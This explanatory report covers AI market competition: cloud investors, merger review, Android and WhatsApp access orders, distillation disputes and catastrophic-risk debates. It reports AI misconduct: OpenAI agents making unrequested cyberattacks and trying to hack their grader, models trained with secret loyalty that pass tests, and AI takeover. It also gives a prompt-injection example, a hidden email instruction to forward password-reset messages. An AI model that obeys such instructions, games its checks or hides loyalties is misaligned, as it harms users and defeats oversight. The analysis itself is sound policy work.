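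Anthropic depends on the cloud companies for sales as well as computing. Their marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with 11% in 2023. A cloud company that wanted to favour its own model could display Claude less prominently or give it worse terms, though it would lose some income by doing so. Google's 13.7% stake alone is a weak deterrent, because Google bears less than 14 cents of every dollar of profit that Anthropic loses. The cloud fees and commissions Google earns from Claude may give it a stronger reason to treat Anthropic well.

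### Whether investors changed what the laboratories did

The best-documented influence is on the equipment that developers use. OpenAI agreed in 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and its public code suggests that the move was still under way 17 months later. Anthropic works with Amazon's chip designers on new versions of Amazon's Trainium chips. According to its own documents, one investor wanted to keep a leading developer from training only on a competitor's chips. Software written for one type of chip often needs rewriting for another, so a developer's choice of chips can outlast the contract that led to it.

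The clearest evidence about releases is the term that barred a developer from launching a model on its own service before its investor's cloud had it. The term does not show whether the developer ever held back a finished model to comply. It covered where and when customers could use a model, not what the model could do.

Microsoft's rights also mattered during OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023, when the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company could continue the work if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. Microsoft's rights and job offers made the threat credible, but the staff had to be willing to leave, so the episode does not show that Microsoft could have replaced the leadership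 by itself.

An investment can also reduce the investor's incentive to build its own models. Executives at one cloud company agreed in a meeting that it made little sense to pay twice for generative AI by funding both the partnership and their own models. If several large companies had reasoned this way, fewer of them would have tried to build frontier models. All three investors now develop their own models, so the effect may have been temporary.

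Other forms of influence are plausible but are inferences. Google can defer money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which might lead Anthropic to release a profitable product sooner or spend less on research that earns nothing. However, Anthropic had historically exceeded those targets and had drawn none of the money by the end of June. The disclosed conditions concern revenue and computing capacity, not how Claude behaves. The public versions of the contracts omit the targets, so outsiders cannot judge how much pressure they create.

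### Why merger control rarely applied

Merger law applies when one company gains a certain degree of control or influence over another. A cloud company can get early access to models and a guaranteed customer without reaching that level. The UK has a broad test, because its regulator, the CMA, can act when an investor gains only "material influence" over a company's policy. It looked at five AI deals and blocked none of them:

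| Deal | CMA decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | May 2024: outside merger control | Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | September 2024: a merger, but cleared | Inflection was not a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: outside merger control | Anthropic's UK sales were too low, and the companies' combined market share was too small |
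| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: outside merger control | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: outside merger control | Microsoft had material influence from 2019 but had not since moved to controlling OpenAI's policy |

Four of these decisions concern the CMA's legal powers and leave open whether the deals were harmful. In the OpenAI case, the CMA believed that Microsoft already had material influence over the company in 2019, when few people saw OpenAI as important. The usual four-month period for challenging a completed deal had long passed, so the CMA could step in only if Microsoft's influence had since risen to a higher level of control.

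The Inflection case shows that the CMA could treat the hiring of a team as a merger. Google and Amazon made similar deals in 2024 with Character.ai and Adept, respectively, whose chief executives moved to senior jobs at the larger companies.

The UK has since closed part of the gap. Since January 2025, the CMA has been able to review a deal in which one company has at least a third of a UK market and more than £350 million in UK sales, even if the other has only some activity in the country. Amazon's investment might meet that threshold, but the CMA would still have to find material influence. Non-voting shares make that influence harder to show, although a supply contract can count as evidence.

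### Proposed limits on cloud investors

Some legal scholars and campaigners want to separate cloud computing from model development. A strict version would make Google sell either its cloud business or its Gemini models, while a milder one would stop cloud companies from owning shares in developers that rent from them. Either would remove a supplier's reason to favour its own model or its partner's. The main objection is that developers would lose their largest backers. According to the FTC, cloud companies were by far the biggest source of money and computing for OpenAI and Anthropic. The objection is weaker for Anthropic now that it can sell shares to the public, but it still applies to new developers. A strict split could also raise costs, because Google designs its chips and models together.

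A non-discrimination duty would require a cloud company to offer chips to competing developers on the same terms as its partners, without changing ownership. But some customers have to wait when chips are scarce, and a customer that commits $100 billion in advance can reasonably expect a lower price than one that rents a few servers for a week. Equal terms for equal orders would therefore do little for small developers. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips. It would be easier to defend a narrower duty that barred the staff who run the cloud marketplace from passing developers' usage figures to the staff who build competing models. Regulators would need to inspect the company's internal systems to enforce it.

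The least intrusive proposal is to make companies notify authorities when they buy partial stakes. Germany already reviews purchases of 25% of a company, and smaller ones that bring competitively significant influence. A 25% threshold alone would not cover Amazon's and Google's current holdings in Anthropic. A low threshold would cover them, but would also delay thousands of ordinary investments that start-ups need. Authorities could limit the notification requirement to large investors that also supply, distribute or compete with the developer. They would then see the contracts early, but would still need evidence of harm to block or change a deal.

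## Closing phones, messaging apps and models to rival AI developers

A developer with enough money and computing power to build a good model still has to reach users. Many people use AI through a phone or messaging app controlled by a company that has its own assistant. If that company keeps out a competing assistant, the competitor loses customers and the interaction data those customers would have produced. AI developers can also exclude competitors by refusing them access to a model or forbidding them to train on its answers.

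### What Gemini could do on Android phones

About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone. They can install ChatGPT or Claude, but Google gave Gemini much deeper access to the operating system. The European Commission found that Gemini had almost exclusive access to the features that let an assistant respond to voice activation, act inside other apps and understand what the user was doing. If a user asked for the usual dinner, Gemini could open a delivery app, pick the dish and add the address. Another assistant could recommend a restaurant, but the user had to place the order.

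Article 6(7) of the DMA requires Google to give competing services the same access to Android's features as its own services have. On 16 July 2026, the day it issued the search-data order, the Commission specified what this means for 11 features that AI services use:

| Feature | What it lets an assistant do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Open when the user holds the button | No |
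| Wake word | Respond to its name, even when the screen is off | No |
| Central access to app data | Search data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unasked, such as a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Ambient data | Use the live microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Structured app integration | Send a message or schedule a meeting through another app | Yes |
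| Screen automation | Operate an app in the background as a person would | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Google's on-device models | Summarize text or recognize speech without a data centre | No |
| The developer's own on-device models | Run them with the same hardware access as Google's | No |
| Background execution | Finish a task while the user does something else | No |

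Google must open these features for free on every brand of Android phone, and the user must agree before an assistant gets access. Google can't reserve a feature for the phone's default assistant. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, competitors must get it at the same time as Google's own services.

Most of the changes are due in the next major version, Android 18, and no later than 1 August 2027. Google has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, so that a user could use one for driving directions and another for email. Gemini will therefore keep most of its advantage for another year. During that time Google can learn from tasks that other assistants cannot attempt, and the order does not require it to share what it learns.

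Phone manufacturers may still choose which assistant to preinstall and may still sell the default position. The US search case showed that people rarely change defaults. The order makes a competing assistant more useful to people who install it, but does little to help it reach people who never look for one.

### Google's security objection

In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who run Android's security and privacy work, set out Google's case against the order. They argue that the order gives unvetted apps the kind of access that malware makers want. An ordinary Android app runs in a sandbox that keeps it away from other apps' data, but an assistant that can operate a banking app has to reach outside its sandbox.

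Their most specific complaint is that Google may require certification for five of the features but not for ambient data, meaning live access to the microphone, camera and screen. They also object to the requirement that users be able to bypass certification, because a scammer could talk a victim into doing so. Outside certifiers could also approve an app without Google's oversight, and Google wants the final say, including the power to suspend an app later.

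Assistants also create a newer risk called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the assistant reads. An attacker might send an email containing an invisible instruction to forward the user's password-reset messages. If the assistant can operate other apps, it might follow the instruction before the user notices.

The Commission mainly answers that users decide which assistants to trust, and that competitors using the live sensors must meet the same conditions for consent and awareness as Google. EU privacy and cybersecurity law still applies, and Google may take security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. Kleidermacher and Liderman's description of "hidden background access" for any app therefore seems overstated. Their objection to the bypass is stronger, because consent is weak protection against a scammer who has already won the user's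 trust.

Prompt injection can affect Gemini as well as its competitors, which is a good reason to test every assistant strictly, but not to reserve the features for one company. Google does know who built Gemini and can fix it quickly, which isn't true of an app from an unknown developer. Giving Google the final say over which apps get the features would address that difference, but it would also let Google delay a competitor. Letting Google suspend an app in an emergency, with a quick review by someone outside the company, might reduce both risks.

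Twelve security specialists signed Google's statement, several of them from companies that test or certify products. Apple also objected to the draft, warning that voice activation could record people by accident (Apple, 2026). Apple has relevant expertise, but it also runs a phone operating system subject to the same law and would not want a similar order.

On 28 September 2026, Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the Android decision in full or in part, according to Digital Policy Alert. The deadlines stand unless the court suspends them.

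### Meta's ban on chatbots in WhatsApp

WhatsApp has more than two billion users. Businesses can connect their software to it through the WhatsApp Business API, which airlines, for example, use to send flight updates. Before October 2025, its terms did not restrict AI assistants, and people could message ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke as if they were contacts. Meta added its own assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025.

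On 15 October 2025, Meta banned AI providers from WhatsApp's business service if an AI assistant was the main thing they offered there. A restaurant could still use AI to take orders. Meta alone would decide whether an assistant was a provider's main offering. The ban applied immediately to new providers and from 15 January 2026 to those already on WhatsApp.

Law360's *EU Moves To Block Meta's WhatsApp Restriction On AI Rivals* reported that Meta justified the restriction by saying chatbots strained its systems. This is plausible, since a person may exchange far more messages with a chatbot than with an airline. But the Italian Competition Authority (2025) found that OpenAI had offered to help pay for running the infrastructure, and that Luzia's owner had asked Meta to exempt at least some kinds of message. Meta accepted neither proposal. If capacity had been the only problem, Meta could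 have solved it by limiting traffic or charging enough to cover the cost.

#### The Italian case

Italy's authority had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta was using WhatsApp to give Meta AI an unfair advantage, and in November it widened the case to include the ban. More than 37 million people in Italy, over half the population, use WhatsApp. In widening the case, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) argued that users would get used to the only assistant available and then be reluctant to switch.

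The Italian Competition Authority also argued that Meta AI would be the only assistant able to train on what users asked it in WhatsApp. It considered this opportunity practically unrepeatable because the market was developing so fast. Even if a ruling several years later reopened WhatsApp, competitors would not get the conversations they had missed. In December the authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms while the investigation continued (*A576*, 2025).

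The argument about lost customers has more support than the one about lost training data. The authority did not measure how much WhatsApp conversations improve a model, and Meta's models have fallen behind those of companies with no messaging app. The ban probably threatened small companies more than OpenAI, which offers ChatGPT through its own app and website. Luzia, for example, started on messaging apps in April 2023 and had no app of its own until January 2024.

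#### The EU order

The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025, initially covering the whole European Economic Area except Italy. It sent Meta formal objections on 9 February 2026 (European Commission, *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures*, 2026). On 4 March Meta let competing assistants back in for a fee. In April the Commission reached the preliminary view that the fee had the same effect as a ban, and it extended its case to Italy (Eunews, 2026). The Italian authority then closed its own case in June (Armellini, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*, 2026).

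A fee per message is particularly hard on chatbot developers. At an illustrative five cents a message, a user who receives 20 answers a day would cost the developer $30 a month, more than a $20 monthly subscription brings in. Meta AI would effectively avoid the charge, because Meta would be paying itself.

On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban. This was only its second interim order under the current rules, after one against the chip company Broadcom (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest (Ribera, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). If Meta disobeys, the Commission could fine it up to 10% of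 its yearly turnover.

Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said the order let OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta has a point about cost, since it pays for the servers that carry competitors' messages. But it carried those messages for free until it had its own assistant to promote. A fee based on cost would be a fairer permanent arrangement than free access or a price that no competitor can afford.

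Meta also argued that chatbot developers did not need access to WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. EU law has often required proof that a competitor cannot do without something before forcing a company to share it. However, the Italian authority relied on a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Under that ruling, if a dominant company built a platform for others to use, shutting out a competitor can be illegal even if the competitor could survive without it. WhatsApp's business service closely fits the description of such a platform.

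Meta appealed to the General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. MLex reports that the Commission has since published its full decision, which rejects Meta's arguments that access was unnecessary, that technical pressure justified the ban and that the fee restored real access. The main investigation continues and has no legal deadline.

### Slack's limits on workplace messages

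Slack, a workplace messaging service owned by the software company Salesforce, restricted access to messages rather than to users. Companies such as Glean sell AI search across all of a customer's workplace software. To answer a question such as "Why did we change suppliers?", Glean might need a Slack discussion, a contract and several emails. Its search works fastest if it can copy these in advance and build its own index.

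In May 2025 Slack changed its terms to stop outside software from copying messages in bulk or keeping them long-term, and barred the use of data from its interface to train large language models. It also limited new commercial apps outside its official marketplace to one request a minute for a channel's history, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, copying ten million messages would take about 15 months, while under the older limits it could take less than four hours. The new limits did not apply to software that a customer built for its own use.

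Slack instead offered a search interface that lets outside apps look up messages when a user asks a question but does not let them keep the messages. Salesforce said it was strengthening safeguards because AI had raised the stakes for how companies use data. Glean told its customers that the change would make it harder to use their own data with the AI platform they had chosen. Salesforce also sells AI search for Slack, so it stood to gain if Glean's product got worse.

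Slack's approach can reasonably be defended on security grounds, because each copy of a message is another place from which someone could steal it, and the copy may remain after an employee deletes the original. In August 2025, hackers stole access keys from Drift, an outside chatbot service, and used them to take data from hundreds of Salesforce's customers. The attack involved Salesforce's customer records rather than Slack's message archives, but it shows that a connected app can expose data even when the main platform is secure.

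A rule that protects customers should apply to every company that wants the data, including the platform's owner. It should also let a customer who understands the risk share its own records with a company that has good safeguards. Slack's ban on AI training protects employees' private messages and does little to stop a competitor from offering search. Its ban on lasting copies is harder to justify on privacy grounds alone, because it applies even when the customer trusts Glean and wants it to keep an index. Slack could have required encryption, outside audits and prompt deletion instead.

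Customer consent does not solve every problem. An employer may agree to share messages that its employees expected to stay within the company, and a platform cannot easily check whether a hundred app developers have deleted their copies. Slack's search interface reduces the second problem, but it also lets Slack control how quickly and how well a competing product can search.

### When AI developers refuse access

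OpenAI and Anthropic benefit when phones and messaging apps are open to them, but they restrict access to their own models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have similar rules. These terms usually allow a shop to put Claude's answers in its customer-service chat, but not to train a general-purpose chatbot on millions of them. The boundary is less clear for a small legal or medical model that overlaps with a product the larger model's developer sells.

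Some developers have no such rule. DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that expressly allows distillation. A company that only wants a good model to distil from can therefore use an open-weight one, although it may be less capable than the best closed models.

Developers can also withdraw access. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a maker of coding software, with less than a week's notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was also short of computing power. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Anthropic restored access in July after a different company bought Windsurf. The timing suggests that Windsurf's expected owner mattered more than the shortage.

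In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude, *Wired* reported. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard industry practice, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's. Anthropic said it would still allow access to compare models and evaluate safety. OpenAI released GPT-5 a few days later, so losing Claude did not stop it from competing. Windsurf was more vulnerable because its customers had come to it partly to use Claude.

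The following month, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by businesses from China and other countries where it does not sell Claude. It cited legal and security risks, including that these companies could use Claude to advance their own AI.

### Accusations of distillation by Chinese developers

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek had just released R1, which performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model at a much lower price. In September, DeepSeek told reviewers for the journal *Nature* that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model probably included text that other AI systems had written.

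Both statements could be partly true. People have pasted many ChatGPT answers onto the public web, so a model trained on it may resemble ChatGPT even if its developer never opened an account. But DeepSeek's reply does not rule out other kinds of copying, and OpenAI did not publish enough evidence for outsiders to check its accusation. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models.

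Anthropic made more detailed accusations that month. It said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Developer | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

The three companies did not immediately answer reporters' questions. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through technical records such as internet addresses, which outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic sells a competing product and had called for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But it could also observe its own customers better than anyone else could, and it seems to have looked closely, since it gave exact figures.

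These exchanges would add almost nothing to the text used in pre-training, but they could matter in post-training. Even 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could help with a particular skill, since DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only about 600,000 reasoning examples. The count doesn't show how many exchanges a developer used, or how much they improved its model. Chinese developers also buy expert tasks and do a lot of their own research, so distillation alone can't explain their success.

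### Security, ownership and competition

Anthropic's main security argument is that a distilled model may copy a capability without its safeguards. For example, a model might learn from Claude how to find software flaws without learning to refuse a criminal who asks for help. If its developer releases the trained parameters, nobody can withdraw them. The argument supports blocking fraudulent accounts and limiting access to the most dangerous capabilities, but gives much less support to a general ban on competing models, which also covers a careful developer that wants to train a safe model on ordinary answers.

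AI developers' intellectual property claims over model outputs are weaker than words like "theft" suggest. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that text produced entirely by AI has no copyright protection, and OpenAI gives customers whatever rights it has in their outputs. A developer therefore has to rely mainly on its contract, as Reddit does against Anthropic. The two disputes are awkwardly similar, because AI companies that defend training on other people's text forbid others to train on theirs. They differ in that a customer who opens an account expressly accepts the terms, while Anthropic disputes that it ever agreed to Reddit's.

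The economic argument for restrictions, like Google's objection to sharing search data, is about free-riding. A developer may spend less on its next model if competitors can copy its current one cheaply. But followers also push down prices and give customers an alternative if the leader treats them badly. Both effects are real, and the better policy depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from copying, which nobody outside these companies can measure well.

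Competition law generally lets a company choose its customers unless it has market power. A refusal by Anthropic is therefore easier to defend than one by Meta. A coding company that loses Claude can buy a model from OpenAI or Google, but a chatbot that loses WhatsApp can reach WhatsApp's users only through other apps they also use. The difference would shrink if one model became much better than the rest, or if all the leading developers refused the same customer.

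A notice period could give product makers such as Windsurf some protection by allowing them time to move to another supplier. Developers could still act immediately against fraud or a security threat. Terms could also distinguish the mass copying of a model's general abilities from ordinary uses of its answers, such as training a small program to sort a hospital's appointment requests. Developers would lose little from that change, and their customers would no longer have to guess which products their supplier might later regard as competition.

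## Whether concentrated control raises or lowers catastrophic risk

Anthropic's security argument against distillation assumes that people are safer when few companies have the most dangerous AI capabilities. But if only one company has them, its leaders could gain power that nobody else can check. People who study catastrophic risks such as coups, engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control therefore disagree about whether a concentrated industry is safer than a competitive one.

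### From commercial advantage to unchecked power

A commercial advantage could end in catastrophe through a chain of four links:

1. A company has more data, chips, money or talent than its rivals.
2. It uses them to build a much more capable model.
3. It keeps that model for its own use, or gives outsiders only a weaker version.
4. Its leaders use the model to gain power that courts, voters and rivals cannot take away.

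On the evidence so far, control of data contributes little to the second link. Google decided against pre-training its base Gemini models on search logs, and Meta fell behind developers that had no social network. Computing power matters more, because a developer needs it to train a model, generate synthetic data and run many copies of the finished model.

AI that does AI research could matter even more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. This could turn a short lead into a large one. Suppose a single number could measure a model's capability, and one developer is four months ahead of another. If capability doubles every year, the leader's model is 26% more capable. If it doubles every two months, the leader's model is four times as capable.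 The leader would need many chips to run its AI researchers, but it wouldn't need a search engine.

The third link is partly a business decision. A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up the revenue from selling it, and gains little if a competitor sells a similar one. A company that controls phones or messaging apps can use that control to keep competitors from reaching users, but not to stop a well-funded competitor from building a model.

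Data probably matters most for the fourth link. Private messages and search records could reveal who opposes a company and who is vulnerable to blackmail, and the owner of a large platform also influences what millions of people read. A company wouldn't need the best model to misuse data this way. But courts and governments can still constrain this kind of power, so data would do more to help someone already trying to seize power than to create the opportunity.

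### AI-enabled coups

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, analyses the last two links. Tom Davidson, of the research institute Forethought, studies how fast AI could advance and how people might use it to seize power, according to the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

Anyone who attempts a coup today needs other people's help, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for such help, so that a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy. They identify three factors that raise this risk.

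The first is AI that replaces people and obeys only the person in charge. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order. The head of an AI company could do something similar on a smaller scale by replacing the engineers and security staff who would otherwise notice and report misuse of the company's models.

The second is secret loyalty. A company's leaders could train a model to serve them while it appears to serve its customers. If an army bought robots that ran on this model, the robots might pass every test and then turn on the government. Models that help train their successors could also pass the loyalty on. Inserting this loyalty requires control over the company's training process, including its post-training data, but not a large data platform.

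The third is exclusive access to very strong capabilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion or hacking. A chief executive with such a model could ask it how to win over key officials, find compromising information about opponents or break into military networks, while the public used a version that refused such requests. People with daily control of the models are better placed to do this than outside investors, whose rights rarely include such control.

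The proposed safeguards address each risk factor. AI companies would write rules against helping anyone seize power illegally, apply them to their own leaders and enforce them inside the company. They would also have models audited for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. Governments would set principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Someone trying to seize power through an army that used models from three unconnected companies would then have to corrupt all three.

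One objection is that no company has a big enough lead. OpenAI and Anthropic have models of similar ability, and the best open-weight models are only about four months behind. This is a good reason to think that a company could not stage such a coup today, but it would no longer apply if automated research widened the gap. A second objection is that having AI models does not give a company control of an army. The company would still have to get its models into weapons, communications or government offices, which would take time and involve people who might raise the alarm. This objection is weaker if the company is working with a president who already commands the armed forces.

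A company's leaders would also choose and pay for many of the controls on themselves, which weakens these safeguards. A rule in a model's instructions offers little protection against someone who can retrain the model. Outside auditors therefore need access to the training process and records of how staff use the models, as well as the finished product.

A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that somebody who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and cannot easily use other people to keep it under control at the same time. A coup attempt could therefore give a misaligned AI (one whose aims differ from those of its developers) an opportunity to take over that it would not otherwise have had. If this is right, preventing coups also reduces the risk of AI takeover, even though only one group can end up in charge. People would then have a reason to care about preventing coups even if they trust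 AI executives.

### How a race could make developers less careful

The opposite concern is that competition leads developers to neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. A larger *µ* means that capability matters more compared with skipping precautions.

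The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The payoffs for each team are:

- 1 if it wins and its AI works
- 1 − *e* if another team wins and its AI works
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it

The letter *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

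Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anybody's capability, including its own, and that one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, *d*. Its chance of winning rises by *d*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the expected benefit is *d* × *s* × *e*/*µ*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does 1/*n* of the time, so the expected cost is *d*/*n*. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none can gain by changing its choice alone, when the benefit equals the cost:

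*s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams choose complete safety. For two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, it gives *s* = 1/2, so each team accepts a 50% chance of disaster because it fears losing as much as it fears disaster.

The risk also depends on how much the teams know about each other's capability. When each knows only its own, a weak team takes more risks to make up for its weakness. In the same two-team example, each team sets its safety at half its capability, so a team with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1 and a team with 0.8 chooses 0.4. When both capabilities are known to everyone, the stronger team wins, but its safety is limited to its lead divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.6, while a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1.

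The formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more opponents.

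In the model, developers might also have reason to make a safety agreement and then break it. With two teams, *e* = 1 and neither team knowing its own or the other's capability, each team's expected payoff in equilibrium is 0.25, because it wins half the time and its AI then works half the time. If both agreed to full safety and kept to it, each would expect 0.5. But if one of them secretly reduced its safety from 1 to 0.8, its chance of winning would rise to 68% and its payoff to 0.8 × 0.68, or about 0.54. An agreement would therefore help both teams, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

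The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions and are not forecasts. The most important assumption is that precautions always slow a team down. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader suggested that developers would have to make AI safe in some ways for it to work well in the real world. This is true of preventing a coding agent from deleting customers' files, but less true of safeguards against rare disasters, because customers may never notice those safeguards. The reader also proposed adding a government regulator, which could change a team's choice by punishing it for taking risks.

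Enmity matters almost as much. Cutting it from 1 to 0.5 removes all the risk in one of the two-team cases. Chief executives probably don't consider a competitor's success as bad as a catastrophe, though some may come close if the competitor is in a hostile country. The assumption of a single winner also makes the race more desperate than an ordinary market, where the second-place company can still earn a lot of money. But only the winner can cause a disaster in the model. In reality a careless company in fourth place could do so too, so the model may understate the danger of having many developers.

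The model leaves out what the winner does with its AI, so an AI that works counts as a success even if its owner uses it to overthrow the government. This omission explains much of the disagreement between people who worry about races and people who worry about coups. A large lead gives a company time to be careful, but it also gives its leaders a capability that nobody else has.

### Safety risks from competition and from concentration

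Vipra and Korinek saw risks on both sides. Competing companies may spend less on safety research and release dangerous capabilities before society has built protections against them, and a small number of developers is easier to monitor. They concluded that a single developer would be better than breakneck competition if it acted responsibly. In 2023 both OpenAI and Anthropic said they wanted to put safety first, but Vipra and Korinek noted that the need for profit and investors' influence could weaken that commitment.

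A concentrated market might also speed up dangerous progress. Companies that face little competition earn higher profits, which they can spend on larger models, and they may be able to corner the supply of chips and skilled researchers. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out this effect because each team's capability is set at random.

Another risk is that much of the economy might come to depend on one model. If hospitals, banks and electricity companies all used it, they would share its mistakes, and an attacker who tampered with its training data could affect all of them at once. The developer could also cut off businesses that had no alternative. More suppliers would reduce this risk even if none of them was especially careful. Large companies can also spend more on lobbying, which may weaken the safety rules they have to follow.

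Vipra and Korinek recommended keeping the market open to new companies while regulating the leading developers rather like public utilities, with standards for safety, privacy and reliability. This seems more sensible than trying to find a safe number of companies, since neither a monopoly nor a crowded market makes developers careful by itself. Such standards would not require developers to agree among themselves on how fast to advance, an agreement that could conflict with competition law.

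### The proposal to slow down together

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

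His first reason was that AI now helps to build AI, which speeds up development. His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the software that graded them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also argued that slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, whereas researchers can learn plenty from current models.

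Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver because the second step could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If three phone makers agreed to delay better cameras for a year, customers would pay the same price for worse phones, and none of the companies would have to worry about another getting ahead. An agreement among AI developers to improve their models more slowly would have a similar effect on someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot. The developers may have a much better reason than the phone makers, but they would also save money and protect their market shares.

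*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the US government to mediate the discussions "or at least enable" them. The government would not have to take part, but a narrow waiver would cover certain safety conversations.

Altman took a different view. He said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Two days after the essay, he added that the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or new legislation. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a company can let evaluators in without any agreement and can often share safety test results lawfully. An agreed limit on how fast models improve carries much more legal risk.

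Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risk, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even when the benefit is clear. The legal publication Lawfare gives the example of developers that design standard tests together and try to break each other's models, while still competing on their products. A coordinated pause is harder to defend. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent one even if outsiders could verify it.

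### The lawsuit of 18 September 2026

Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, in a federal court in California. They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. They say that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions worth less. They are asking for an injunction and triple damages.

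The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that they rely on press reports and the executives' own public statements:

- In July, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement that described strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.
- On 12 September, Amodei published his essay, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support the same day.
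- Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption.
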